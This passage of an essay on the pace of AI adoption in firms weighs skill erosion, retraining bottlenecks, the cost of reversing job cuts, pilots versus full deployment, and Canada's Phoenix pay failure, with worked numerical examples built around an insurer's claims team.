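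But Anthropic is a poor guide for the claims team. Its staff built the tool, so they already have the related knowledge that Cohen and Levinthal thought firms need. Their work also leaves a digital record. METR's estimate covers tasks with clear answers, which a disputed storm claim does not have. Anthropic decides when to retire its own models, while the insurer has to follow its supplier's dates.

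Most importantly, Anthropic still has its experts. METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Anthropic is an example of fast adoption by skilled people, which provides no evidence about firms that let such people go. Other firms would also struggle to copy Anthropic, because it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including details of bottlenecks, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers.

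### The case for pacing

Firms that squeeze learning into less time get less out of it, as the research on time compression diseconomies suggests. Haste also tends to bring its gains before its costs. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) uses a model by Caosun and Aral in which a worker hands a share *u* of the work to AI and does the rest by hand. Output is

(1 − *u*)*S* + (*α* + *βS* − *γu*)*u*

where *S* is the worker's skill, *α* is what the tool contributes whoever uses it, *β* is how much the worker's judgement adds, and *γ* makes each extra bit of delegation less useful. Skill gradually moves towards (1 − *u*) times the level the worker would reach by doing everything by hand.

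Suppose a fully practised worker has a skill level of 100 and produces 100 without AI. With *α* at 90, *β* at 0.5 and *γ* at 30, a worker who hands over half the work produces 112.5 on the first day. Skill then declines towards 50, and output settles at 75, lower than before the firm bought the tool. A manager who looks only at the first few months sees a success. *The Capability Transfer* assumes that firms judge managers over three years, and gives managers a discount rate of 0.33 a year. Such a manager values output three years away at about 37% of today's, compared with 74% for a worker with a rate of 0.10.

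With a better tool, say *α* = 150, output would start at 142.5 and settle at 105, still above the original level even though the worker has lost half their skill. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the quality of the AI largely determines whether lost skill matters for output.

#### A labour market that can retrain only so many people

Haste can also harm people outside the firm. In *Too fast to adjust*, Levy Yeyati (2026) assumes that AI eventually automates 35% of work and asks what changes if this happens sooner. Displaced workers must retrain or otherwise adjust before they find new jobs, and only a limited number can complete this process each year.

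In his reference case, the limit is 2.6% of the workforce a year. A worker who faces no queue takes about nine and a half months on average. His formula implies about 15 months if 2% of the workforce is already waiting, and nearly four years if 10% is. As the wait lengthens, more people give up and leave the labour force, for instance by retiring or claiming disability benefits.

Levy Yeyati compares two transitions with the same total amount of automation. The slow one takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of eventual adoption, and the fast one takes 4.4 years. In the slow transition, 8.0% of displaced workers leave the labour force persistently, a figure he matched to American survey data. The share rises to 26.0% in the fast transition.

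Faster adoption also brings the productivity gains forward, so it can still be worthwhile. Levy Yeyati calculates how much full adoption would have to raise labour productivity above its starting level for the faster transition to break even. One version of the calculation counts only market output, and the other also counts the free time of people who leave work, which he values at 58% of the earnings they lose.

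| Most people who can complete retraining in a year (share of workforce) | Break-even gain, counting free time | Break-even gain, market output only |
|---|---|---|
| 5.25% | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| 2.63% (reference case) | 7.2% | 12.0% |
| 1.31% | 9.0% | 15.5% |
| 0.44% | 7.6% | 13.6% |

The required gain falls again in the last row because many workers leave even when the transition is slow, so moving faster causes fewer additional departures. For comparison, he uses a low and a high scenario based on OECD research from 2024, with productivity gains of 4.1% and 9.4%. In the reference case, only the high scenario justifies the faster transition, and only when free time is counted. Those scenarios predate today's agents, and larger gains would strengthen the case for moving fast.

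Levy Yeyati assumed the retraining limit instead of measuring it, so the 26% shows what would follow from a shortage and is not a forecast. The break-even gain also depends heavily on the share of work that AI eventually automates. Counting free time, it falls to 3.8% if that share is 25% and rises to 9.9% if it is 45%.

Levy Yeyati models a labour market, so applying his result to one firm is only an analogy. The insurer's retraining capacity would be the hours its experienced handlers can spend teaching colleagues to supervise the agent. If everybody's job changes in the same quarter, juniors have to wait for that help, and some may start approving whatever the agent proposes. The insurer's position is easier than an economy's because it can hire trained people from a rival. But in his model retraining capacity does not shrink when adoption speeds up, whereas the insurer cut its own when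 half its experienced handlers left.

The model also shows that a decision can benefit a firm but harm the country. In the reference case, displacing one more worker at the busiest point slows everyone else's retraining, which costs them 1.29 years of average earnings. Five years later, the cost is 0.46 years. The employer pays none of this, so even if McManus is right that each company gains by moving faster, the economy could lose when they all do.

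### Steps that are hard to undo

Much of the disagreement about how fast to adopt AI depends on what it costs to correct a mistake. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), a theoretical paper, shows that a firm that has given a task to AI because it is cheaper, after allowing for risk, never gains by giving it back to a person. The proof assumes that the AI's cost never rises, that the person's cost stays the same and that switching between them costs almost nothing. Under these assumptions, firms have little reason to hesitate. A price rise like GitHub Copilot's breaks the first assumption, and switching back is no longer cheap if the person has left.

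A firm can, at little cost, cancel a monthly subscription or end a trial in which the agent drafts proposals alongside the handlers. Redundancies are expensive to reverse, and a firm may be unable to recover an old system after switching it off and deleting the records. A firm can reasonably try steps that are easy to reverse quickly and on weak evidence, but should want much better evidence before cutting jobs or retiring a system.

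#### Cutting a team now or after a trial

Suppose a firm could save £1 million a year by cutting a team, but there is a 30% chance that AI cannot do the team's work and the firm will have to rebuild the team. A year's trial with the team still in place would show whether AI can do the work.

If the firm cuts the team now, it gains £1 million during that year but faces a 30% chance of paying to rebuild. If it waits, it gives up the £1 million but avoids the rebuilding cost, because it cuts the team only if the trial succeeds. Whichever it chooses, after that year the firm will have the team only if the AI does not work.

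Waiting is better when *pR* is greater than *S*, where *p* is the chance of having to rebuild, *R* is the cost of rebuilding and *S* is the yearly saving. With a 30% chance of having to rebuild and a yearly saving of £1 million, waiting is better if rebuilding costs more than about £3.3 million. If rebuilding costs £5 million, the expected cost of cutting now is £1.5 million, so waiting is better by £500,000. If it costs £2 million, the expected cost is £600,000, so cutting now is better by £400,000.

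At these odds, waiting a year is justified only if rebuilding would cost more than 3.3 years of savings. Replacing customer service staff whom a firm can train in a few months, like those Klarna hired again, is unlikely to cost that much, but replacing engineers with decades of experience in car design might.

The example leaves out many factors, some of which favour waiting. Customers suffer while the firm rebuilds, and their losses belong in *R*. Some knowledge cannot be rebuilt at any price. Other omitted factors favour cutting sooner. Rivals may take customers during the year, which adds to the cost of waiting. Staff may guess the trial's purpose and leave anyway. AI may also improve enough during the year for a firm that cut too early never to need to rebuild.

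The weakest assumption is that the trial would show whether AI can do the work. If it detected only half of the cases in which AI cannot, the break-even rebuilding cost would double to about £6.7 million. A trial over a mild winter would reveal little about storm claims. Experienced handlers may also correct the agent without anyone noticing, making it seem better than it is, so the insurer would learn more if juniors settled some of the claims without asking them. A three-month trial would cost only £250,000 in lost savings. If it were as informative as a year-long trial, waiting would be better whenever rebuilding cost more than about £830,000.

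#### Canada's Phoenix pay system

Canada's government took a step that was hard to undo, though it did not involve AI. By early 2016 it had eliminated about 1,200 pay adviser posts across 46 departments and agencies and replaced them with 460 advisers and 90 support staff in one centre (Office of the Auditor General of Canada, 2017). It was also introducing a new pay system called Phoenix. Executives cancelled a pilot in one department that would have tested whether Phoenix was ready for the whole government, according to the Office's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System*.

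Phoenix then failed to pay tens of thousands of employees correctly and on time, and the auditors found it less efficient and more costly than the 40-year-old system it replaced. Global News reports that the government expects a replacement to cost more than C$4.2 billion, and that the Auditor General thinks it will cost even more. The auditors blamed the management of the project, so job cuts are only part of the explanation. But the government had given up both the trial that might have revealed the problems and many of the people who could have corrected the errors.

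#### Starting small

AI adoption that is easy to undo at first may become hard to undo later. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models people who copy their more successful colleagues, gain skill by practising and lose it by relying on AI. In this model, a period of low AI prices can leave most people dependent on AI even after prices return to normal. Two groups with the same average skill and the same level of AI use can also end up in opposite states, depending on whether the skilled people are the ones who use AI. An insurer that tracks only its handlers' average skill could miss this difference.

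A pilot lets a firm start learning without committing. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares deploying AI fully now, running a pilot and waiting. With full deployment, the firm earns money at once and learns something, but the installed system benefits from only part of later progress in AI. A pilot costs a little and earns nothing, but it builds know-how that makes a later deployment worth more. Waiting costs nothing, but the firm learns nothing from it.

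| Expected quality of AI next period (today = 1) | Share of the improvement an installed system captures | Value of deploying now | Value of a pilot | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 1.8 | 80% | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 |

Faster progress makes AI more valuable but can weaken the case for deploying it fully today. When the expected quality of AI rises from 1.8 to 2.4 and a system deployed now captures little of the improvement, the value of deploying now rises by 0.114 and the value of a pilot rises by 0.609. The argument that a careful redesign will soon be obsolete therefore applies to a hasty one too, unless the firm can easily change the underlying model. In the first row, full deployment becomes the better choice if the firm would lose more than about 0.215 in business to rivals by running a pilot.

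Tewari chose the numbers to illustrate the model, and he works for a firm that invests in AI companies. The model also assumes that a firm knows in advance how much a pilot will teach it, which is rarely true. Still, he sensibly suggests that firms use pilots to learn things that will remain useful after the current AI model is replaced, such as which exceptions need judgement and how to measure quality, and that they decide beforehand what result would lead them to deploy or stop.

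### Keeping skills during fast adoption

A firm that moves quickly can use some of its gains to keep its people able to do the work. Singh and colleagues point out that this lowers current output, because people are doing tasks that AI does better.

Tools that give hints instead of answers have the best experimental support, including the AI tutor in the high-school trial. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews further trials with similar results. In trials with 1,222 participants, the later loss was concentrated among people who had asked the AI for solutions instead of hints. In another trial, with 211 participants, access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. The gains were concentrated among participants who used the assistant to explain concepts, and those who had it write text lost their gains once they no longer had access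 to it.

People chose how to use the AI in both of those reviewed results, so only the high-school trial tested hints as a design. That trial involved teenagers learning mathematics, and researchers still need to test hints on experienced staff. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* proposes asking people to try first, delaying the AI's help and giving partial hints, but its experiment did not test these measures.

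Regular practice without AI is commonly recommended, but the advice has less direct support. Singh and colleagues list methods that institutions use, such as AI-free settings, a minimum number of cases that staff must handle unaided before they get access, and rules that make people commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. Shell, the oil company, requires early-career employees to frame a problem before they use AI.

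In an experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), researchers withdrew an AI assistant without warning after 15 fraction problems, and the people who had used it did worse on the next three. The experiment does not show how much unaided practice would have prevented the drop in performance, or whether ten unaided claims a month would keep a handler's judgement sharp.

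Keeping written records of the reasons for decisions is mostly a proposal, and the evidence comes from cases and is mixed. A note would have preserved the fact about the weather station, but Naur's compiler team had full documentation and still misunderstood the design. Records are part of a sound exit plan, so an insurer may want them even if they don't preserve skill.

The case for keeping experts through the trial period rests on theory. *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (2026) models a firm that builds up a reserve of workers while it adopts AI. In a model by Singh and colleagues, a firm whose staff cannot easily move to another employer gains most by giving practice to the least skilled, who have the most to learn. If staff can move, the firm may do better to give the practice to its more skilled staff, who might otherwise leave for jobs that develop them further. A more reliable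 AI also needs human back-up less often, which weakens one reason for keeping people in practice. Ford's weekly design reviews put a similar idea into practice, but Ford has not published a comparison with teams that lack them.

An insurer that cannot afford to keep all ten experienced handlers for a year could keep the two or three whose knowledge nobody else has. Running the test of fifty unusual past claims before anyone left would help to identify them.
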